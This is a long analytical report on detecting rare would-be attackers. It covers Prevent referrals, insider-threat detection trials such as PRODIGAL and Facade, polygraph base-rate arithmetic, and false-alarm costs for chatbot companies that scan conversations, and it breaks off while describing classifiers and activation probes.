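Lord Anderson, then the interim Prevent commissioner, recommended keeping Prevent open to people fascinated by extreme violence, and the government agreed. The Home Office's *Key principles of Prevent*, published in February 2026, quotes the view that an extreme ideology is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for entry. The practical argument for this is that Prevent already has trained assessors and a panel in every area.

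Critics object to giving a counter-terrorism programme more power over people who have committed no crime. Rights & Security International's *New Prevent data is clearer* criticised the government's focus on "monitoring and changing what children and teenagers think". The Home Office responds to such concerns by saying that a referral creates no criminal record and that Channel is voluntary. But consent applies only to the support, and the police assess the child and search their records before the family can refuse it. Autistic people could be especially affected. Around 36% of people referred had at least one mental health or neurodevelopmental condition, most commonly autism, and a teacher could easily mistake an autistic pupil's intense interest in weapons or disasters for a dangerous fixation.

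According to FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review finds*, an independent commission on counter-terrorism warned that violent but non-terrorist cases could overwhelm Prevent's panels and cause them to miss people who were moving toward terrorism, the programme's original focus. The commission blamed many unsuitable referrals on a shortage of mental health and community services.

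The alternative is a separate route for people fixated on violence. The children's commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, wants local safeguarding teams, which would include counter-terrorism police, to assess the children who are now referred to Prevent. Fulford recommended a single agency or structure to "record, monitor and coordinate interventions" for young people who pose a high risk of serious harm. Under either arrangement, agencies could help a violent child without first deciding whether he might become a terrorist.

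A separate route would raise its own civil-liberties problems. Recording and monitoring children because of what they might do would create a register of potential killers, most of whom would never kill anyone. Prevent's remit is at least tied to a legal definition of terrorism, whereas "fixated on violence" could describe a fan of horror films or a student of genocide. If the main purpose were to protect the public, officials would also be under pressure to drop the consent requirement. And with counter-terrorism police on the safeguarding teams, a child could avoid the Prevent label but still be scrutinised by the same officers.

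The government has not yet chosen between the two approaches. The inquiry's second phase, on violence-fixated people, began on 8 July 2026, according to Landmark Chambers, and ministers expect its report in spring 2027. Nine local authorities have tested monthly meetings to make sure violent but non-terrorist cases reach another service after leaving Prevent. The authorities handled about 50 cases in a year, which is enough to find gaps in the handover but far too few to show whether the meetings prevent killings.

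The Home Office is also working with technology companies to find people online who are at risk of engaging with illegal terrorist content and refer them to Prevent before they commit an offence. This work still focuses on terrorism, so it would not have covered the American school shootings that Rudakubana looked up in class in 2019.

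## Searching for insiders in a company's computer records: the ADAMS experiment

Prevent's officers dealt only with people somebody had reported. An employer that fears theft or sabotage by its staff can instead search everyone's computer records for insiders, the security term for employees or others who use their authorised access to do harm.

An insider resembles a first-time misuser. He logs in with a valid password and does things his job allows, such as opening files, so no single action has to look wrong. Nearly everything else he does is ordinary work. He may also have a clean record. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, cite an early study of insiders who attacked computer systems in critical American industries, in which only 30% had significant earlier violations, such as arrests.

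Most of the differences make detection easier for the employer. It knows each person's job and colleagues, and it usually has months or years of records of the same person using the same computers. The harm also happens on its own systems, so the warning sign it detects can be the theft itself, such as someone copying secret files to a removable drive. A chatbot company has only a conversation about harm that would happen somewhere else. Its one advantage is having the user's own words, which can reveal intent better than a count of copied files.

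### A real company with simulated thieves

Few researchers have been able to test insider detection on a real company's records. An exception is Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes PRODIGAL, a system that the defence contractor SAIC and four universities built under the programme. The researchers used it to search the records of about 5,500 computer users at an organisation whose name remains secret.

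Commercial monitoring software on the users' workstations recorded logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing, programs and web addresses. It produced about 1,000 records per person per day, or 5.5 million a day overall. The researchers worked in a closed facility with coded identities instead of names, but the monitoring was still much broader than a chatbot company can carry out.

Real insiders are too rare to test a detector on, so an independent red team from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, simulated them. The team wrote scenarios based on documented cases, chose real employees whose normal work fit each scenario, and added invented records to their real ones. About 0.2% of users became simulated insiders, and their malicious activity fell on about 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day). The researchers received the answer key only after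 submitting their results.

The paper covers September and October 2012. In the main scenario, three employees conspired to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival business. September had 13 simulated insiders, active on 98 user-days, and October had six, active on 44. The insiders therefore averaged about a week of suspicious days each, much more than a person who misuses a chatbot once would leave. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) reported that the simulated records made up only about 0.5% of each October conspirator's activity, but the detectors could find a surge in file use over five consecutive days.

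PRODIGAL summarised each user-day in more than 100 numbers, or features. These included the number of email attachments sent, the number of workstations used and the share of file activity that involved removable drives. Some detectors covered a single kind of activity, such as file copying. Others were built to find a known type of insider, such as a saboteur or a fraudster. A larger group, the anomaly detectors, searched all the features for unusual combinations, with no preset description of what an insider would do.

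One of the best anomaly detectors was Relational Pseudo-Anomaly Detection (RPAD). It took a sample of real user-days and generated an equal number of fake ones by choosing each feature separately at random. A fake day might combine heavy printing with a programmer's file activity and a manager's email. RPAD then learned to tell real days from fake ones and gave high scores to real days that looked fake. Like the other detectors, it ranked the days so that analysts could start with the most unusual.

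### How far down the list the insiders were

In October, RPAD had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.979, which means it had a 97.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen insider day above a randomly chosen ordinary day. Even with this high score, an average of 2.1% of ordinary days ranked above an insider day. Young and colleagues put the month's total at about 150,000 user-days, so this amounts to about 3,150 ordinary days.

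An analyst who reviewed RPAD's top 50 days for October would have found two insider days and 48 false alarms. To find 37 of the 44 insider days, the analyst would have had to review 5,000 days, more than 99% of them ordinary.

Senator and colleagues also reported a lift of 65 for one list of the 50 top-ranked days, which means the list contained 65 times as many insider days as 50 days picked at random. With a base rate of 0.08%, that gives a positive predictive value of about 5%. If only one day in a million were an insider day, about one flag in 15,000 would be correct at the same lift.

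Which detector was best also depended on how many days the analysts had time to review. The table shows how many of September's 98 insider days each of three detectors had found by different points in its list.

| User-days reviewed | RPAD, using each user's own days | RPAD, using all users on the same day | "Ambitious leader" detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 500 | 3 | 20 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 57 | 48 |

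The "ambitious leader" detector looks for someone who recruits colleagues to steal intellectual property. The researchers did not know the red team's plan, but their guess was close, and the detector did very well near the top of the list. It found only five more insider days in the next 4,500 days on the list, because it ignored days that did not fit its assumptions. OpenAI's investigations of known groups have a similar strength and weakness. RPAD relied on fewer assumptions and eventually found more, but only after more reviewing than most security teams could do.

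Analysts do not need to find every malicious day, since one can lead to the rest. In October the red team ran two conspiracies, and the first insider day from each appeared 13th and 17th in the best detector's ranking. An analyst who recognised either day could have checked whom that employee had been messaging. If the person had acted alone, checking his messages would find nobody else, and if he misbehaved on only one day, the detector would have only one chance to rank him highly.

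*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to 16 months and 28 scenarios. The best detector changed from month to month, but analysts needed a single list, so the researchers averaged the scores of several detectors that broadly agreed with the consensus but differed from one another. The combined list had a monthly AUC between 0.75 and 0.93, usually within about 5% of the best single detector's. This is useful because nobody can know in advance which detector will work best on the next insider.

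The false-alarm rates in the tables are uncertain because the researchers treated everything the real employees did as legitimate, although some of them may have been stealing files too. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure the true rate for this reason. The scores also depend on what the red team chose to simulate. A detector for unusual web use performed poorly in the 2013 tests because the simulated thieves did little on the web, so it might do better against insiders who used the web more. In 2013 Senator and colleagues described PRODIGAL as "not yet ready for deployment".

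### Comparing people with their own past and with their peers

An anomaly detector measures new activity against a baseline, a description of normal behaviour. PRODIGAL used both own-baseline detection, which compares a person with their own past, and peer-baseline detection, which compares them with other people, such as everyone in the company or everyone with the same job.

Suppose an employee normally copies up to 12 files a day and one day copies 90. If she has worked there for 200 days, the figure stands out. On her first day, the detector has nothing to compare it with. On her second day, it has only one earlier day for comparison, and a harmless second day has a 50% chance of being busier than the first. After *n* days of unchanged work, the chance that the latest day is the busiest so far is 1/*n*. A detector that flagged every new record would therefore need 1,000 days of history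 to bring its false-positive rate down to 0.1%. A detector that also measured the size of the jump could need fewer days, but it would still need some history.

Someone who opens a chatbot account and asks for help with an attack has no earlier conversations to serve as a baseline, so even an alarming request is not a change in behaviour. Waiting for a baseline to build up would not solve this. A version of PRODIGAL for operational testing used a rolling four weeks of records, whereas Livelsberger asked his published questions within an hour. A user who returns every day with violent fantasies creates a different problem, because those fantasies become his normal behaviour. Young and colleagues gave a similar warning about insiders who turn malicious gradually.

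Peer-baseline detection can work from the first day, but it finds people who are unusual, most of whom are harmless. Suppose a company compares a million new users with one another and flags the most unusual 0.1%, and one of the million is planning an attack. The company will flag 1,000 people, at least 999 of them harmless. They might include a toxicologist, a crime novelist and a historian of genocide. It would flag the same number if nobody were planning anything. The planner might not be among the 1,000, because a few questions about guns and fireworks are not very unusual.

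A narrower peer group helps, since a toxicologist's questions look normal beside those of other toxicologists. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google has used this idea since 2018 to detect misuse by insiders. The system estimates whether an employee would be expected to open a particular document, database table or internal website. The estimate is based on the employee's type of job and length of service, and on the colleagues with whom they share meetings, code reviews, managers and a cost centre. It does not require the employee's past behaviour, so the system can assess new employees and people who have just changed teams.

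Google tested Facade on its real records by asking 15 employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. The system detected these simulated attackers with a false-positive rate below 0.01%, and as low as 0.0003% for single events. Kantchelian and colleagues explained that the rate has to be so low because a company that logs 10 million events a day would get 10,000 false alerts a day at a rate of 0.1%, compared with 30 at 0.0003%. They accepted that such a strict standard makes the system miss more attacks.

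Facade is the best evidence here that an employer can detect one suspicious act by someone with no history of misconduct. But in place of personal history it uses detailed knowledge of the person's working life, and a chatbot company has no record of its users' meetings or managers. The company could group users by country, language or usual topics, but this would rarely show whether a question about poisons is part of someone's job. Facade also needs a history for whatever the employee opens, so it leaves out the first time anyone opens a file, when there are no earlier readers to compare them with.

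### The critical path to an insider attack

Senator and colleagues noted that computer records often can't explain why someone's behaviour has changed. For that, investigators may need personnel files, organisation charts and project assignments. Some government agencies also question their staff with a polygraph. Shaw and Sellers's critical-path model gives investigators a way to organise what they learn from people and files. It describes four elements that tend to build up, roughly in this order, before an insider acts:

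- Personal predispositions include psychiatric or alcohol problems, difficulty getting along with others, earlier rule-breaking and contact with hostile groups.
- Stressors are events that put pressure on a vulnerable person, such as a death in the family, debt or a bad performance review.
- Concerning behaviours are signs that other people can notice, such as arguments with colleagues, absences or breaches of security rules.
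- Problematic organisational responses include ignoring these signs, investigating them badly, or dismissing the person in a way that increases the danger.

*Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*, a later summary of the model, adds "crime scripts", the steps that insiders take to carry out the act.

The model relies heavily on other people. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for concerning behaviour. In another, on attacks in the financial sector, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, and in 64% of those cases it was a coworker.

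Even an employer can miss this information. Privacy rules limit what managers can learn, and coworkers may keep quiet to protect a colleague's career. Aaron Alexis, who carried out the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, had never been convicted of a crime, but police records from before the attack documented his psychiatric problems and risk of violence. Neither his employer nor the organisation responsible for his security clearance had looked at them.

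A chatbot company can't ask a user's coworkers about him or check his personnel file, so it usually can't tell whether he has started missing work or frightening his colleagues. The idea of a problematic response applies more directly to chatbot companies. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who was fired for spying on executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He blamed the hack on humiliating treatment by security staff. Banning a chatbot user could also add to a grievance, although one man's explanation of his own crime is weak evidence that it would.

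Like the studies of lone attackers, this research started with people who had already done harm. Shaw and Sellers acknowledged that only a small minority of people with these predispositions become insiders, and that the ability to predict who will act is "not well established". They recommended the model mainly for assessing employees whom security staff had already noticed.

### Language models as log reviewers

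A language model could in principle read an employee's records with some understanding of the job, as an analyst does. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that this might help with two old problems: analysts must keep adjusting the baseline for each user, and existing detectors produce more false positives than people can review. But most of the recent tests use synthetic data, which can make detection look easier than it is. *Chimera* (2025) used language models to simulate both ordinary employees and insiders. Existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the simulated records, compared with 0.99 on an older synthetic dataset from CERT. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

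Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, gave two models 385 synthetic log messages, four of which showed insider activity. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, found all four. But Sonnet also flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and GPT-4o about 45%, so only 9% of Sonnet's flags and 2% of GPT-4o's were correct. If one message in 10,000 were malicious, instead of one in 96, only about 0.1% of Sonnet's flags would be correct. Sonnet also had an advantage over GPT-4o because it had generated the messages.

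Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *RedChronos* that their language-model system reduced manual log review by about 90% at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. This figure does not measure how many real insiders the system dismissed.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured that loss in a simulated company, where it was known which activity was an attack. The attacks included stolen accounts and misused software as well as malicious employees. Detectors that learned the normal behaviour of each person, device and service produced 317 false positives a day. When limited to ten a day, they found 7% of the attacks. Adding a language model to review alerts removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks that reached it. The odds that an alert was real were therefore about six times as high if it survived the review.

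The best complete system, which used Google's Gemini 4 under strict limits on what it could dismiss, kept 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. It kept only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. The systems did even worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where they found a red team's activity only once within the limit of ten false positives a day.

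*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a synthetic company. Nine raised few false alarms about employees during a clean period, but the tenth flagged 39 out of 48. Eight of the ten treated an employee as a suspect when a colleague had taken over his account.

The main test flagged an employee for investigation only if he showed at least two suspicious signs within a week. This rule worked for the two deliberate insiders but excluded a third employee, who had only left a password or similar secret in a piece of work by accident. A malicious person who leaves a single sign would escape it too. Flynt therefore ran a separate scan for events serious enough to need attention on their own. For a chatbot company, the equivalent is a content classifier that can flag a single alarming conversation.

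## The polygraph calculation: how rarity produces false alarms

Some agencies that look for insiders question their staff with a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses as they answer. An examiner then judges from the charts whether the person was lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by a National Research Council committee of scientists, examines whether the US Department of Energy could use the polygraph to find spies at its laboratories. Its conclusion depends largely on a short calculation that applies equally to a system that scans chatbot conversations.

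### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee found 57 usable studies of polygraph accuracy. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and they showed that the test separates lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. An employee who once talked too freely at home about work may not know the truthful answer to a question about disclosing secrets.

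The committee assumed an accuracy index (the same measure as the AUC in the ADAMS tests) of 0.90, which is better than it expected polygraph screening to achieve. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and compared two settings. In the strict setting, an examiner fails people on fairly weak signs of deception, while the lenient setting requires strong signs.

| Result | Strict: spies | Strict: others | Lenient: spies | Lenient: others |
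|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 |

The strict setting catches eight of the ten spies, but it also wrongly fails 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16%. Loyal employees outnumber spies 999 to one, so 16% of them is far more people than 80% of the spies. Only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy, and the agency would have to investigate all 1,606 to find the eight spies.

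The lenient setting correctly passes 9,951 loyal employees and wrongly fails only 39. But it catches just two spies and passes the other eight. About one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, so a failed test is stronger evidence than before, though still probably wrong.

The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everybody loyal would be correct for 99.9% of them. Passing the test is also weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The National Research Council committee nevertheless believed that many security officials treated people who passed as "cleared", and warned that this could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

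The committee measured false alarms with a false positive index, the number of harmless people flagged for each true case. The index is about 200 for the strict setting and 20 for the lenient one. It depends most on the base rate. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, 83% of those who failed the strict test would be guilty, and 98% of those who failed the lenient one. Lowering the base rate from one in two to one in 1,000 raises the index about a thousandfold. Accuracy matters less. According to National Academies Press' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the 2003 report, raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts false alarms per true case by about two-thirds when the test catches half of the guilty.

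In practice, agencies seemed to prefer lenient settings. Only 3% of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations at the Defense Department produced significant responses or substantive information. The FBI tested about 700 of its staff after the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an employee who had spied for 15 years, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. The committee thought Hanssen would probably have passed three such tests during his career as a spy. But flagging too many people also does damage. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in effect suspended the officers, sometimes for years. Cumming (2007) reported in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* that the department ended general polygraph screening of applicants and employees in October 2006.

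### A hundred planners among a billion users

For a chatbot company, the base rate is probably thousands of times lower. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack in a given year. The company's detector flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of harmless users. Trained staff then review every flag, upholding it for 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users.

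| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Harmless users per planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1 billion | about 10 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | about 1 million | about 11,000 |
| Kept after review | 81 | about 10,000 | about 123 |

The number of planners is an educated guess. Silver and colleagues drew their sample from 160 American shootings over 14 years, or about 11 a year in a country of roughly 300 million people. The same rate among a billion users would give about 40 a year. That figure leaves out bombings, stabbings and plans that are never carried out, but most countries have fewer shootings than the United States.

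Fewer than 1% of the people who remain after both stages are planning anything, even though each stage does well by ordinary standards. A flag from the detector multiplies the odds that a user is a planner by 900, and the reviewers multiply them by another 90. If the company referred everyone who remained to the police, officers would look into about 123 harmless people for each planner and would never hear about 19 of the 100 planners.

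For half of the referrals to be right, the company could wrongly refer no more than 81 people, or about 8 in every 100 million users. The two stages in the example wrongly refer 1,000 in every 100 million, so the company would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of more than 120 without missing any more planners. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests a more selective process than the one in the example, but most of a small number of referrals can still be wrong, as the lenient polygraph setting shows.

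If each flag takes five minutes to review, the first stage takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for around 45 people. A large AI company could easily afford that. But if the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless users every week, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers. The rate per conversation has to be lower still. If a typical user has 200 conversations a year and the detector's errors are independent, it can flag only about five harmless conversations in a million to stay within a yearly rate of 0.1% per user.

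Reviewers might also have trouble staying alert. At five minutes a flag, a reviewer would work for about 930 hours, nearly six months, between one planner and the next. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who monitor systems for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the shift gets longer. The assumption that reviewers will keep 90% of the planners may therefore be optimistic. A company could mix known test cases into the queue to keep reviewers in practice and measure how many they miss.

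### Changing the assumptions

A higher base rate would make a much larger share of referrals correct. With 10,000 planners among the billion users instead of 100, the same two stages would keep 8,100 planners and 10,000 harmless people, so about 45% of referrals would be correct. Any estimate of the base rate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the share of correct referrals changes almost in proportion to the base rate.

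To make false alarms a smaller share of all alarms, the company has to scan a group in which planners are more common. Simply scanning half as many users would halve the false alarms, but it would also halve the number of planners scanned. Suppose instead that relatives, teachers or police officers had already reported 10,000 users as worrying, and that 100 of these were planning attacks. The detector would then flag 90 planners and about 10 harmless people. This approach does not help with first-time misusers whom nobody has reported.

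The assumption that reviewers escalate only 1% of the harmless users they review is also fragile. The National Research Council committee explained that the false-positive rates of successive tests multiply only if the tests are independent. A company might test its reviewers on ordinary conversations and find that they wrongly escalate 1%. But the harmless conversations that reviewers see in practice are ones the detector has already flagged by mistake, and many of these will mislead people for the same reasons. Suppose that 5% of the million false flags come from users writing realistic first-person stories about violence, and that reviewers escalate 80% of those users and 1% of the rest. They would then escalate 49,500 harmless users, nearly five times as many as before.

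Knowing the first verdict can make this worse. The committee warned that polygraph examiners who see their colleagues' results will probably agree with them more often, making their judgements look more consistent but become less accurate. A company could reduce the problem by hiding the detector's score and reasons from the reviewer, although the reviewer would still know that the case had been flagged.

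One advantage of dependence between the stages is that the chain might keep more than 81 planners. The detector is likely to flag those who write most openly about their plans, and reviewers will also find them easier to recognise. The chain will mostly lose people like Livelsberger, whose separate questions sounded ordinary.

A company may not overcome these problems by looking for more signs, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. He imagines a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or purchases made. Each attribute matches a suspicious profile by chance in 0.5% of innocent people. The probability that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But there are so many possible sets of 15 that a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 innocent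 people in every million, or 226,000 among a billion users.

The same applies to the combination of questions Livelsberger asked. A detector designed before the attack would have had to watch for thousands of other combinations, and each would have added its own false alarms.

The people such a system observes most would be falsely flagged most often. If heavier use of a service doubled the chance of each match to 1%, Pollanen's formula would give a false-alert probability of about 8%, more than 350 times higher. He also found that correlations between attributes make screening less reliable. But his model counts every match equally, and a detector that gives more weight to rare and informative signs should do better.

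Computer security researchers have long had this problem. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that low base rates would swamp intrusion detection systems with false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needed to be.

### A much commoner condition

Detecting people who may be suicidal is a very different statistical problem because they are 15,000 times more common than people planning an attack in the example above. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) calculated that this came to 1.2 million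 of the 800 million weekly users at the time.

At this higher rate, the same detector applied to a billion users finds 1.35 million of the 1.5 million true cases and wrongly flags about 1 million other people. That makes 57% of its flags right, compared with one in 11,000 for planned attacks. After a second review with the same error rates, more than 99% of the remaining flags are right. The improvement over planned attacks comes entirely from the higher base rate.

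The comparison makes the search for suicidal users look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI counted what people wrote. Reading a conversation can settle whether it contains an explicit indicator, but not whether the user will carry out an attack. Reviewers can disagree even about text. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, including those about suicide, agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, and a user's intentions are presumably harder to judge than a chatbot's reply.

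OpenAI's estimate is uncertain too. The company warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. If the true figure were only 0.05% of users, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 0.145%. Unless the company corrected for the errors, it would report a rate nearly three times the true one.

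Given these numbers, searching for people who need help is more attractive than searching for people who will attack. People who need help are common enough for most flags to be right, and offering support does limited harm to someone who does not need it. Some attackers would be among those flagged, since a third of the shooters in Silver and colleagues' study had been suicidal in the previous year. But even if all 100 planners were among the roughly 2.3 million people flagged, they would make up one in 23,000 of them. A company that used a distress detector's flags to send police officers would face the original base-rate problem again. The detector's published accuracy would still look impressive because it would measure how well the system finds distress.

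### Choosing a threshold by the cost of each response

A detector with a tiny positive predictive value can still be worth using. A mass shooting does so much harm that many people would accept 123 unnecessary enquiries to prevent one. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which concerns attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools, reached a similar judgement. Its detector produced many more false alarms than expected because of the base rate, but the researchers preferred to have analysts sift through them rather than risk missing more attacks.

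How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is a planner, *B* the benefit of a response when the user is one, and *C* its cost when the user is harmless. The benefit is the harm an attack would do multiplied by the chance that the response prevents it. A company should respond if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging the terms shows that the response is worthwhile if there are fewer than *B* / *C* harmless people for each planner among those flagged. A company can also use the rule to set a detector's threshold. The likelihood ratio of the evidence must exceed *C* / *B* times the number of harmless users per planner in the whole population, so the evidence must be stronger when planners are rarer or mistakes do more harm. The National Research Council described the same rule, which statisticians use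 in medical diagnosis.

The next table applies the rule with invented values. One unit of harm is the annoyance of getting an overcautious answer from a chatbot, and an attack does a million units.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user (*C*) | Chance of preventing an attack | Benefit (*B*) | Harmless users tolerated per planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | 1 | 2% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
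| Suspending the account | 50 | 5% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| A police visit | 2,000 | 40% | 400,000 | 200 |

After the first stage, there are about 11,000 harmless users per planner, and only the cautious answers pass the test. After the second stage, there are 123 per planner, and all three responses pass, with the police visit having the largest net benefit. But if a police visit does 5,000 units of harm to a harmless user instead of 2,000, the company should tolerate only 80 harmless users per planner, and the visit fails the test. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about the harm of a visit from an armed officer.

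OpenAI already uses some of the milder responses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats showed warning signs of violence. It also planned to give every user less detail about past mass attacks. The second measure avoids the detection problem because nobody has to decide who is dangerous, but it inconveniences every historian and journalist who asks.

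OpenAI responds with increasing severity to people who look for child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported that ChatGPT will show a warning, remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. This approach makes sense under the cost rule because each repetition raises the odds that the user means it. But like OpenAI's pauses for violent chats, it does little about a person who misuses a model only once.

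The case for requiring strong evidence before calling the police rests on principle as well as costs. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) argues that, because the law should not punish thoughts, a company should refer a user only when a human reviewer finds a serious risk to life or physical safety and, as a rule, when the danger is imminent and the target identifiable. This standard would protect many harmless users, but it would also exclude some planners who would be referred under the cost rule.

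The National Research Council committee set out how an agency could do a full cost analysis of polygraph screening, then advised against relying on one. The damage from a spy whom the test missed was the hardest quantity to estimate. Many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level employees who naively tried to sell a few secrets, but a successful spy could do enormous harm. The damage from attacks varies just as widely. The committee also saw no scientific basis for putting some effects, such as changes in staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy, on a single scale.

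The rule is still useful for exposing assumptions. A company that sends police to 10,000 harmless people a year has implicitly decided how much those visits matter. The simple version also leaves out some effects. Police who make 10,000 extra visits have less time for other cases. If users learn that the company reports people on weak evidence, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few who might have been talked out of violence. But the prospect of a report may also deter some attackers. The committee believed that polygraph tests probably deterred some spies, but was struck by how little evidence there was for this.

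### When a prevented attack looks like a false alarm

To use any of these formulas, a company has to know how often its detector is right. For some kinds of misuse, it can find out by reviewing what the detector flags. When OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse in November 2026, a partner company, fal, reported that reviewers had confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing one while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praised the company in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* for publishing an evaluation, which makers of such classifiers had rarely done.

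A planned attack has no equivalent of the image. If police visit a planner and he gives up, nothing happens afterwards, just as nothing happens after a visit to a harmless person. Suppose the company refers the 81 planners and 10,000 harmless users from the example, and police visits stop half of the planners. Anyone who counts attacks will find about 40 and conclude that 0.4% of the referrals were right, when the true figure is 0.8%. If the visits stopped all 81, the system would appear to have found no dangerous people.

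Other ways of counting can make a detector look more accurate than it is. The National Research Council committee criticised polygraph field studies for including cases in which the examination itself had affected the outcome. An employee who fails may face harder questioning and confess, which confirms the result, but a spy who passes isn't questioned further, so nobody discovers the error. Similarly, police who visit a flagged user may find drugs or an unlicensed gun and make an arrest, which would count as a success even if the user had never thought of attacking anyone.

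Missed attackers are much easier to see than false alarms. After an attack, investigators search the attacker's accounts, as they did in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge, and the public learns what the company missed. An attack that did not happen gets no such attention, and harmless people visited by the police have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Executives who respond mainly to public criticism will therefore tend to lower their referral threshold after each attack, whether or not the extra referrals prevent anything.

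The standard scientific solution would be an experiment in which the company acted on a random subset of flags and ignored the rest. This would be indefensible for police referrals, because if the company deliberately withheld 1,000 of the 10,081 names, it would expect to leave about eight planners unreported. An experiment with cautious answers or warnings would be much easier to justify, but attacks are so rare that it could measure only whether users kept asking about violence.

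Police could instead record what they found at each visit, such as weapons, a written plan or evidence that the person had scouted a target, and report it to the company in a standard form. This would identify many prevented attacks, though it would miss planners who had not yet done anything outside the chat. A company could also run a new detector over old conversations from before it began making referrals. Since nobody had intervened in those cases, later attacks would be a fairer test of the detector, if the company had kept the conversations and could match them to the attackers.

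## Classifiers that judge a single conversation

When a new user types a worrying request, an automated system has to score it within seconds, usually from the conversation alone. AI companies mainly use text classifiers, probes and language-model reviewers for this. In 2026, Google and Anthropic published figures on how often some of their detectors raise false alarms. The figures cover biology, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, and hacking, but not plans to shoot or stab someone.

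### How the detectors work and what they cost

A text classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each conversation a score, and the company acts when the score passes a threshold. To train its classifiers, Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and what to block, then generates artificial conversations that illustrate them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that scores the user's message first, then rescores the exchange as the model writes its reply, so it can judge the answer in light of the question. But running a second model on every conversation is expensive, and an early version of Anthropic's system added 23% to computing costs.

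A probe is far cheaper because it uses work that the chatbot has already done. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation (*x*) by a weight (*w*) learned from labelled examples, then adds the results to a constant (*b*):

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

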